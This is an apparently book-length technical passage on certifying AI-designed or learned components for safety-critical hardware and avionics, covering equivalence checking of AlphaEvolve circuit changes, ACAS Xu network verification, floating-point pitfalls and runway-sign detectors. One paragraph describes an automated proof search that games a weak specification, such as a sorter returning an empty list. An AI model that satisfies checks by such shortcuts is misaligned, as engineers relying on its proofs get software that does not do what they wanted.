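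The better figure comes from Intel's testing of its Pentium 4. Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each, or 10¹³ instructions in all, and Cheng and colleagues infer that a processor's accuracy should be at least this high. But 10¹³ is the amount of testing Intel did and doesn't measure how often the Pentium 4 was wrong. Intel's engineers also had reasons to trust the logic before testing it, because they had designed it.

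The paper also proves a limit on the errors introduced by merging two parts of the diagram that agree on every sample but differ elsewhere. If there are T rounds of merging and the program compares K samples each time, the probability that the resulting error rate exceeds δ is at most T/(Kδ). The program used at most a million samples per node. With K = 10⁶, δ = 10⁻¹³ and only one round of merging, the limit is ten million, which is no guarantee at that accuracy because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 2 × 10¹⁴ samples.

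Even a real accuracy figure for a chip, like a neural network's average error, would not show which inputs give wrong answers. Logic errors are repeatable, so a program that uses those inputs in its main loop will fail at once, while a program that never uses them will never encounter the errors.

Some processor instructions jump to another part of a program if two registers are equal. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million random samples will almost certainly include no equal pair. A learning program trained only on those samples would produce a circuit that always treats the registers as unequal and never jumps. With 64-bit numbers, this useless circuit would be wrong for only one random pair in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, an error rate nearly two million times lower than the highest accuracy in the table implies.

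The actual chip does not have this fault, or Linux would not have started. Ordinary programs often compare equal numbers, and the old test programs among the examples presumably did too. But the test programs offer no protection against a rare combination that none of them contains, perhaps an interrupt that arrives during a particular memory operation. In a hand-written design, engineers who suspect such a case can look for it in the interrupt logic, which has its own few pages of code. Cheng and colleagues could identify large blocks in their design, such as a control unit and an arithmetic unit, but the logic for one output bit in one part of the diagram took 33,224 gates.

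The researchers write that their method "completely eliminated" the manual programming and verification that take up most of a processor's design time. The method still depends on verification to some extent, because its examples came from earlier verification work. They also say that formal methods, which could guarantee complete accuracy, do not apply because they need a formal specification. Yet the researchers had a hand-designed processor whose registers behave the same way as those of the generated one. Proving that the two have the same logic would have settled the question of accuracy, but it would have required the hand-written design that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

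### Proving that two circuits are the same

Google's AlphaEvolve system uses language models to suggest changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote part of the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running AI models. The system started with a circuit for multiplying matrices that Google already trusted, and removed unnecessary bits from it. Google's chip designers confirmed that the new version was correct and put it into an upcoming TPU.

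The sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 255 + 255 = 510, which fits in 9 bits. If the designers set aside 10 bits for it, the tenth is unnecessary because it is always 0, and removing it saves a little space and power without changing any answer.

Google DeepMind writes only that a proposal has to pass "robust verification methods". The standard method for a change like this is equivalence checking. The checker feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that gives 1 if they differ. It combines the results into a single signal that is 1 if any pair differs. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input that makes this signal 1. If it finds one, engineers can investigate that exact case. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input.

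Most real circuits also contain registers, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs. The checker usually pairs each register in the old design with one in the new design and compares the logic that feeds them. If both designs start in the same state and each pair of registers receives the same value on every clock tick, the designs never diverge.

Testing every input is impractical even for a modest circuit. Two 32-bit numbers have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. A SAT solver avoids this by analyzing many inputs at once. For instance, it might prove that the tenth bit of a sum is 0 for all inputs without trying each one. The solver can still run out of time, and multipliers with very different internal structures are notoriously hard to compare.

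Once engineers have proved that the new circuit is logically equivalent to the old one, they can trust its logic as much as they trusted the old circuit's, even though nobody knows why the language model suggested the change. Such a proof would not have been enough for Thompson's tone detector, whose behaviour did not follow from its logic. TPU designers use other tools to check that signals arrive in time and that the chip stays within its power limits.

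Sometimes a bit is unnecessary only because the upstream circuits never send certain values. The engineer then has to give the checker this assumption and show separately that it is true. If someone later changes the upstream circuits, the proof may no longer apply.

The change was small, and the tools that turn Verilog into gates found the same saving on their own, so the finished chip might have been no different without AlphaEvolve. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. The engineers did not need to find that circuit intuitive if they proved it equivalent to a trusted one.

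Ordinary software is harder to compare automatically, because a program can loop any number of times and use any amount of memory. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up code for calculating with encrypted data. A human programmer still reviews the best version before it enters the software library, and the paper calls an automatic check that the old and new code are equivalent "an unsolved research problem". When AlphaEvolve sped up code for one of Google's AI models, the engineers tested each version on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

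### Trusting the tool or checking its output

Safety standards addressed automatic design tools long before language models existed. A compiler, for example, turns a programmer's code into the binary that runs in the aircraft, and a compiler bug can introduce a fault even when the code is correct. The standards let the developer either show that the tool is trustworthy, which is called tool qualification, or verify the tool's output without relying on trust in the tool.

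In aviation, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces or reduces a step of the normal process and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, defines five levels of rigour for qualification. The most demanding, TQL-1, applies to a tool that could insert an error into level A software. The tool's developers must do much the same work on it as is required for the airborne software. DO-254 has a similar rule for hardware, under which a design tool needs no qualification if someone independently assesses its output.

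The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, reaches much the same result using two criteria. The first is whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or leave one undetected. The second is how likely a later step is to catch the error. Together, these determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool gets level 1, and needs no qualification, if it can't introduce or miss such errors or if later checks are very likely to catch them.

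Nobody could realistically qualify a large language model at TQL-1, since its weights, like any other neural network's, are hard to trace or subject to coverage analysis. It may also answer the same request differently on different days. Developers who want to use one for safety-critical design therefore have to verify its output. Chip companies are used to this, because they routinely run equivalence checks on the gates that conventional tools produce from human-written Verilog.

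The checker then becomes the tool that has to be trusted. It can't add a fault to the chip, but it could miss one, so DO-178C would place a checker for software at one of the two least demanding levels, TQL-4 or TQL-5. Some SAT solvers reduce the need for trust by recording every step of their proof, which a separate and much simpler program can then check. A bug in the solver does no harm unless the simpler program misses it too.

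Mathematicians separate search from checking in the same way. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a program, evolved by AlphaEvolve, that searches for a better limit on how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results, so the researchers converted the solution into exact fractions and recalculated everything, replacing each logarithm with a fraction that erred on the safe side. A bug in AlphaEvolve's program would therefore not invalidate the final result.

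For an aircraft component, checking the output also requires meeting the other rules for its assurance level. A reviewer can read a few changed lines of Verilog and trace them to the requirement for the multiplier, but elemental analysis of the generated processor would be extremely difficult, even if someone proved its logic correct.

### When the specification is wrong

The next step is to have an AI system write a complete design along with the evidence that it is correct. *Veritas* (2025) describes an attempt at this with very small circuits. A language model writes a circuit as a list of logical conditions, and an ordinary program converts the list into Verilog by fixed rules. The researchers compared the lists with trusted versions and found that those for all the adders, subtractors and multiplexers (circuits that select one of several inputs) were equivalent. They also combined such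 parts into a simple arithmetic unit for 4-bit numbers.

These circuits were far simpler than a processor. The adders handled numbers of at most 4 bits, so a computer could have tested all 256 input pairs almost instantly. The researchers also already had a correct version of each circuit, so they learned nothing new from the model about how to build one. But they did not have to trust the model, because comparing its output with the correct version could expose its mistakes.

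A new design has no trusted version to compare it with, so someone has to write a formal specification. A language such as Lean or Dafny lets an AI system write a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. The checker does not test whether the specification describes what people wanted. If an engineer specifies only that a program must take a list of numbers and return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the proof is easy. The engineer should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

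A human programmer would be unlikely to make that mistake, because everyone knows what sorting is for. An automated search that is rewarded for any accepted proof lacks this knowledge and may well find the shortcut. The specification therefore has to state requirements that engineers used to leave unsaid. If an AI system wrote both the specification and the program, someone has to review the specification with particular care, because the same misunderstanding could appear in both.

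An equivalence check has the same weakness, because a design that passes it keeps any mistake in the original. If AlphaEvolve simplified the spoiler logic described earlier, the new version would still keep the spoilers shut when the wheels skid on standing water, and the proof of equivalence would be valid. The generated processor would likewise have copied any errors in the simulator that supplied its examples.

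A proof that every gate in a chip computes the right function can miss physical faults. In Intel's Atom C2000, for example, a circuit that supplied a clock signal could wear out after a year or two in service. Cheng and colleagues mention the chip as a warning of what a faulty processor can cost, since Cisco alone set aside $125 million to replace products that contained it.

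## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Google's chip designers could prove a machine-made circuit correct because they had a trusted circuit to compare it with. Most neural networks have no trusted reference, since people tend to train a network when they can't write down the right answer for every input. The networks proposed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are an exception because they are meant to reproduce a table that engineers had already computed. They are also very small, so they should be among the easiest safety-critical networks to prove correct. Researchers have been trying to do so since at least 2017.

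### A table too big for the aircraft

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For its planned successor, ACAS X, engineers compute the advice in advance. They describe an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities. They assign a very large penalty to collisions and a smaller one to unnecessary alerts. A computer then scores every action in every situation and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advice with the best score.

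ACAS Xu uses such a table to choose which way a drone should turn. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It has five possible outputs: "clear of conflict", which means that the drone needn't do anything, and a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right.

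Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 GB, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory.

Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others proposed replacing the table with a neural network in 2016. A later version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous actions and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs a score for each action. Each has about 13,300 weights and constants. All 45 together need less than 3 MB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), several hundred times less memory than the table.

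This is a favourable case for certification because the table contains a reference answer for each of its points, so engineers can count a network's mistakes at those points instead of estimating an error rate from a sample. But a real encounter almost always falls between the points. The original system then interpolates by taking a weighted average of the neighbouring scores, whereas a network computes its own value. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but argue that such tests cannot show that a network never gives faulty advice.

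### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. It is possible for ReLU networks because each neuron is either on, and outputs its sum z unchanged, or off, and outputs 0. If we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly find its largest and smallest outputs.

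Verification is difficult because each extra neuron can double the number of on/off patterns. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network.

A network with two neurons shows how a proof works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The cheapest method is to calculate interval bounds, which means working out the range of each neuron separately. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2. This is true but too weak, because the calculation ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x and can't both output 1. Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this:

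- If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Bounds are still useful because they can make a split unnecessary. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, interval bounds alone show that the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. A verifier therefore uses bounds to determine whether each neuron is always on or always off, and splits only on those the bounds leave undecided.

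Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method of linear programming. The engineer states the opposite of the property, for example that some input in the range makes y greater than 1, and the program searches for such an input. It treats each neuron's sum and output as separate variables and at first allows outputs that don't follow from the sums. It then repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. If the program finds values with no mismatches, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

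Reluplex was a large improvement on general-purpose tools. On eight simple problems about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each, the best of the other tools solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. In the main experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the states of the rest.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

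Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties people might want the networks to have. The times in the table are totals for all the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
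| 3 and 4. In certain situations with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
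| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the same disagreement, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would deal with it. But retraining changes the weights, so the old proofs would not apply to the retrained network and would have to be redone.

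The researchers later decided that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. In certification terms, the requirement had failed validation. The researchers may well have been right, but an inspector would want to know why a property that seemed desirable before the check became unnecessary after 35 networks failed it.

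The size of network a verifier can handle depends mainly on how many neurons can switch on or off within the stated range of inputs. With 300 neurons and a wide range of encounters, some proofs took Reluplex more than a day. If the range covers only slight changes to one input, most neurons don't switch, and the network can be larger. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) applied a verifier to image classifiers with a few thousand neurons, trained with a method that discourages neurons from switching. The verifier was still too slow for a large benchmark, and the paper used only 32 images from each of two collections.

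Other verifiers avoid splitting and rely on overly wide bounds, as in the first step of the two-neuron example, so they can handle larger networks but sometimes cannot reach a decision. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison on collision-avoidance networks that found no tool both scalable and able to settle every question. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts Reluplex to the convolutional networks commonly used for images, still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique could work on real networks.

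A proof about slight changes to one picture applies only to that picture. Katz and colleagues considered a stronger property, that no small change to any input can alter the output much, but they could prove it only for networks smaller than the ACAS Xu networks.

### Collisions that the proofs did not rule out

Each of the ten properties concerns one calculation by one network. In flight, ACAS Xu recalculates its advice every second while both aircraft move, and the next advice may come from a different network. Engineers might prove that a network always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but a system that alternated between strong left and strong right turns every second would also satisfy this property. The drone would turn 3° one way, then 3° back, and continue almost straight towards the intruder.

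Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, which is called closed-loop verification. They made conditions easy for the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed the advice immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

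Bak and Tran's method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run a network of any size or design on each one. To avoid simulating every possible flight, they worked backward from the collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by details such as speed and heading. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks on those situations. It kept only the ones in which the network's advice would have led to the collision, then went back another second.

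If the program runs out of earlier situations, the system can't reach that collision. If it gets back to a distance of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where ACAS Xu starts to give advice, it has found a path from an ordinary encounter to a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed each path on the original networks, without rounding.

Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. They suggest extending the system's range or adding "do not turn" to the possible advice. The first change would probably require retraining the networks for a larger range, and the second would change the advice the system can give, but neither would correct a mistake in training.

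In another, more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system ordered a turn that took the drone back into it. In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing jumped from −180° to 180°. Both values mean directly behind the drone, but a network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the collision.

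Bak and Tran did prove the system safe when the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But the system is meant to work at speeds as low as 100 feet per second, and they found a collision at 964. The proof also applies only to the version that rounds its inputs. They suggest that rounding could make certification easier, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

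Random simulation was a poor way to find these encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in the original evaluation of ACAS Xu. When the aircraft were climbing or descending relative to each other, a batch contained 0.07 unsafe encounters on average, or about one per 21 million simulations. Across 150 million such simulations, the fastest drone in an unsafe encounter was flying at 343 feet per second, so a tester might have concluded that faster drones were safe.

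These results do not show how often the networks would cause a collision in real airspace, because the simulations sampled speeds uniformly, including some extreme ones. Engineers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces the overall risk, and a system can reduce that risk while causing a few new collisions. Bak and Tran analysed the networks rather than the table, so a perfect copy of the table might lead to some of the same collisions.

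### The network in the proof and the network in the aircraft

A proof usually treats a network's numbers as exact, but computers normally store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. With 32-bit numbers, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different programs may add them in different orders, so their results may differ.

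Jia and Rinard showed that these small differences can invalidate a proof. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise objects in small colour photographs. For 32 images from each collection, a verifier reported that no change within a set limit could alter the network's answer. Jia and Rinard then ran the networks with five calculation methods from a popular software library, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image within the limit that the network classified differently. They found such an image in half of the 64 cases that used the fastest method, which has the largest rounding errors.

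The images were deliberately borderline, so fewer than a quarter of ordinary proofs would fail in this way. But a verifier that ignores rounding does not flag borderline cases. In ACAS Xu, such a case would be an encounter in which two actions have almost the same score, and a rounding error could change a left turn into a right turn.

Reluplex itself used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if it exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

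Proving a slightly stronger property than necessary leaves a margin for rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard accept this as a guarantee only if someone also proves that the errors are smaller than the margin. A verifier can do this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the result holds only for the method of calculation that the verifier models. Another option is to restrict the weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps, so that the program can remove small errors completely by rounding. Researchers have studied the training of such networks much less than that of ordinary networks.

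Developers must also install the trained network on the aircraft without changing what it does. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), by Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, explains how to show that the network's behaviour has been preserved. It separates the model in the training software from the version on the aircraft's computer, and puts a precise description of the model between the two. The airborne version preserves the model's meaning if it still passes the tests that the trained model passed.

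It doesn't always have to be identical. Let R be the largest error that the requirements allow and E the largest error of the trained model on the test data. If the airborne version differs from the trained model by at most R − E on those data, its own error is at most

E + (R − E) = R

Suppose a network is allowed to misjudge a distance by up to 10 metres, and the trained model is never wrong by more than 7. The airborne version's estimates can then differ from the trained model's by up to 3 metres. If the trained model is sometimes wrong by the full 10 metres, the airborne version has to reproduce its estimates exactly.

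Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for the description. Each level includes the previous one and leaves less room for differences, but takes more effort to achieve.

| Level | What the description adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics | Which inputs to multiply by which weights |
| SL1 | The format of the numbers | What happens if the result is 128 but the format stops at 127 |
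| SL2 | The order of the operations | Which two products to add first |
| SL3 | How the hardware carries them out | Whether the processor rounds after a multiplication or only after the next addition |

At the highest level, the two versions give identical outputs, down to the last bit. Valot and colleagues report that models can meet the same requirements as the originals even when they use less precise numbers or run on an embedded computer. But the comparison covers only the test inputs. A proof like those for ACAS Xu covers every input in a range, so applying it to the aircraft would require either a limit on the difference between the two versions across that whole range or an exact copy of the arithmetic that the proof modelled.

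### Keeping a list of the network's mistakes

A safety net uses the reference table more directly, by storing the correct answer for every point where the network disagrees with the table. In flight, a simple program returns the stored advice if the current situation is on the list, and otherwise uses the network. Unlike a runtime monitor, which has to detect problems during operation, a safety net contains a complete list of known mistakes before take-off.

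Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe an earlier version from 2021 that divided a reduced set of encounters into 304,000 boxes. Verifiers tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and any box without a proof went into the safety net. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a broader assessment that used a simpler method, in which they ran the networks on every point in the table and stored the points the networks got wrong.

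They tested this on two open-source stand-ins for ACAS X. HCAS gives horizontal advice and VCAS gives vertical advice.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

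Both would fit in the 512 MB of a current flight computer. On a workstation, each answer took less than 60 microseconds, and the system needs one per second.

The argument for certification does not depend on how the networks work inside. Christensen and colleagues trained them on every point in the table and tested them on the same points. This works here because the system first rounds each real situation to the nearest point, so the networks never receive a new input. It would normally be bad practice, because a network can memorise its training data and fail on anything new. Even a very poor network would be acceptable, though it would need a longer list. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach meets the European regulator's demand for a bound on generalisation error, because the error is zero at every point.

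The networks therefore serve only to save memory, and at this size they may not do that. A plain list with one byte for the correct action at each point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. It would give the same advice as the safety nets, take up less space and need no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, but storing two actions in each byte would reduce the plain VCAS list to about 17 MiB. They compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for a real ACAS X table, which covers far more situations than HCAS or VCAS.

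The saving would matter more for the real system, but nobody has tested a safety net at that scale. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They present their work as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of a certified system's size.

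The guarantee also applies only at the table's points. HCAS divides bearings into steps of 9°, so an intruder 40,000 feet away and 3,000 feet to one side counts as directly ahead. The original tables interpolate between points to soften the jumps between them. The proof for the 2021 version covered agreement across whole boxes, and Christensen and colleagues leave a similar proof for their own version to later work.

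If the aircraft's computer adds numbers in a different order from the workstation, rounding errors might cause a network to make a mistake at a point where it was right on the workstation, and that point would not be on the list. Engineers can avoid this by running the full comparison again on the aircraft's hardware, or by reproducing the workstation's arithmetic exactly.

A network that matches the table meets its specification, but it is only as safe as the table, so someone still has to show that following the advice keeps aircraft apart. This is easier to show for the reduced version. When Bak and Tran fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved in about a minute that the networks were safe with rounded inputs. The collisions appeared when they let the speeds vary, as a real system must. None of these studies reports that a regulator has accepted the networks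 for flight.

Safety nets suit functions with few inputs and a known right answer at every point. For collision avoidance, engineers can also write the operational design domain largely as a list of numerical ranges. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) says that operating conditions in more complex settings are extremely challenging to describe, and that the description is often incomplete. A network that finds a runway in camera images has no table of correct answers for every possible picture, so its developers can't list all its mistakes in advance.

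## Runway signs and emergency braking: from a network's error rate to a system's failure rate

At a large airport, pilots find their way to the runway by reading signs beside the tarmac. Red signs give mandatory instructions such as "no entry", and yellow ones give information such as the name of a taxiway. Konstantin Dmitriev of the Technical University of Munich and his colleagues trained neural networks to find these signs in camera images. They wanted to see how far aviation's existing rules can accommodate a learned component.

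Developers can't list every picture the camera might take, so they have to estimate from a sample how often the network is wrong. An aircraft's safety assessment instead requires the chance that a whole system fails in an hour of flight. That chance also depends on how the network's misses are spread, so a network that misses a sign in one picture out of ten can be good enough, while one that misses it in one picture out of a hundred can make the system fail fifty times more often than allowed.

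### A network that finds signs

The first case study, from *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, covers three uses of a real network in a hypothetical system. In the simplest, the system reads each sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it, so a failure has only a minor effect and assurance level D is enough. The second use is a safety monitor that warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the pilot doesn't react, which would require level C. In the third, the network helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself, which would require level B or A.

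The software shrinks each camera image to 128 × 128 pixels and passes it to YOLOv2, a small and well-studied detection network. The network draws a box around each sign and labels the sign mandatory or informative. Ordinary text-recognition software would then read the words inside the box, but the study tested only the network.

The researchers required the network to find at least three signs in one image, to take no more than 100 milliseconds, and to achieve an "average precision" above 95% in normal light and clear visibility. They define average precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present. Most engineers would call that recall, and use "precision" for the share of detections that are correct. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, which the researchers checked for separately with pictures of other objects that had text on them.

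The researchers found no public collection of airport-sign pictures, so they made one with FlightGear, a flight simulator. A script moved the camera along taxi routes at four American airports and labelled each sign from the simulator's map. The final set had 500 pictures, with 55% for training, 15% for validation during training and 30% for testing. They also took about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube and labelled them by hand.

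A detection counted as correct if the label was right and the network's box overlapped the true one by more than half. At first the network did worse on the test pictures than on the validation pictures. The researchers found that the most common causes of its failures were conditions with too few training pictures and mistakes in the reference boxes. After several rounds of correcting these problems and retraining, the network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test pictures combined.

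This is sensible debugging, but it weakens the final score as evidence, because a test set used to decide what to fix and when to stop no longer shows how the network performs on new data. The sample is also small. By the formula for failure-free testing given earlier, 50 independent pictures without a miss would support only the claim that the network misses fewer than about 6% of such pictures. The researchers describe the test on real pictures as a demonstration of the method, not a full-scale test.

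### Why level D is within reach

DO-178C has 43 verification objectives, of which only nine apply at level D. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) examined each of these nine and each of the development objectives. They concluded that a frozen network can meet all of them if its developers organise the project in a certain way.

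In their scheme, the network is trained before the software project begins. The finished network then serves as the project's low-level requirements, because it is a list of multiplications and additions that a programmer can turn directly into code. The high-level requirements remain ordinary sentences, for example that the network shall recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. At level D, developers don't have to trace or review low-level requirements, so they don't have to explain the weights. The table shows the main objectives.

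| What DO-178C asks for | Lowest level | What the developers can offer for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and consistent high-level requirements that trace to the system's requirements | D | Written requirements and a review by colleagues |
| A program that meets these requirements, in abnormal conditions too | D | Tests on pictures, including some with poor light or no sign |
| A test for every high-level requirement | D | Folders of test pictures, each named after a requirement |
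| Low-level requirements that trace to high-level ones | C | Nothing, because nobody can say which requirement a weight serves |
| Tests that cover every low-level requirement | C | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Tests that run every statement in the code | C | Full coverage from a single picture, which shows very little |

In the runway-sign study, the researchers also counted the training pictures as part of the high-level requirements and had colleagues review them. AVSI considers training data a poor substitute for written requirements. A reviewer looking through 275 training pictures will probably spot a mislabeled sign, but may well not notice that a whole kind of sign is missing.

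The scheme also depends on how the developers classify the weights. DO-178C has a category for files of settings that change what a program does without changing its code, and a file of weights seems to fit it. But even at level D, the lowest level that requires any evidence, developers must show that such a file is correct and complete, which means verifying all the behaviour it produces. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they don't put the weights in that category. A regulator who disagreed with that choice could reject the argument even at level D. No regulator has had to decide, because the system is hypothetical.

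### Two networks for level C

Europe's regulator initially excludes machine learning from levels A and B, so developers there can aim no higher than level C. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried to reach level C by adding a second network, as different from the first as they could make it, and a monitor that compares the two. They argue that each network then needs only level D assurance, even though the whole system performs a level C function.

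| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and labels signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes likely places and then examines them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of the pictures | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also call for different hardware and separate testers, but the study tested the networks only as models, not on an aircraft's computer.

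The monitor accepts the first network's answer if both networks give the sign the same label and their boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The average overlap on the FlightGear test pictures was 0.66, and the researchers set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. At that minimum, two boxes of equal size can pass with slightly less than half of each box inside the other. The researchers don't report how often the monitor accepts a wrong answer. The spread of the overlap values is also hard to check, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, and numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.66 can't have one above 0.47.

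If one network misses a "no entry" sign and the other finds it, the monitor marks the output as invalid. If both miss the sign, their outputs match, so the monitor doesn't detect the error.

The researchers examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They report meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the networks as models instead of as finished programs. They say that using two networks justifies the remaining five, but in their detailed table they apply this argument to only four and leave the fifth to conventional methods they did not apply. These four include tracing the low-level requirements, covering them with tests and running every statement. A single network can't satisfy them in any useful way, so the case for level C depends on the claim that the two networks rarely fail together.

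### How much a second network helps

Suppose each network is wrong in one case out of 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that a share β of each network's errors has a common cause that always affects both, such as glare on a sign. If each network has an error rate of p, the chance that both are wrong is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

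The first term covers errors with a common cause, and the second covers the remaining errors that coincide by chance. The table uses p = 0.01.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Both wrong about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 cases |
| 1% | 5,000 cases |
| 10% | 925 cases |
| 50% | 200 cases |

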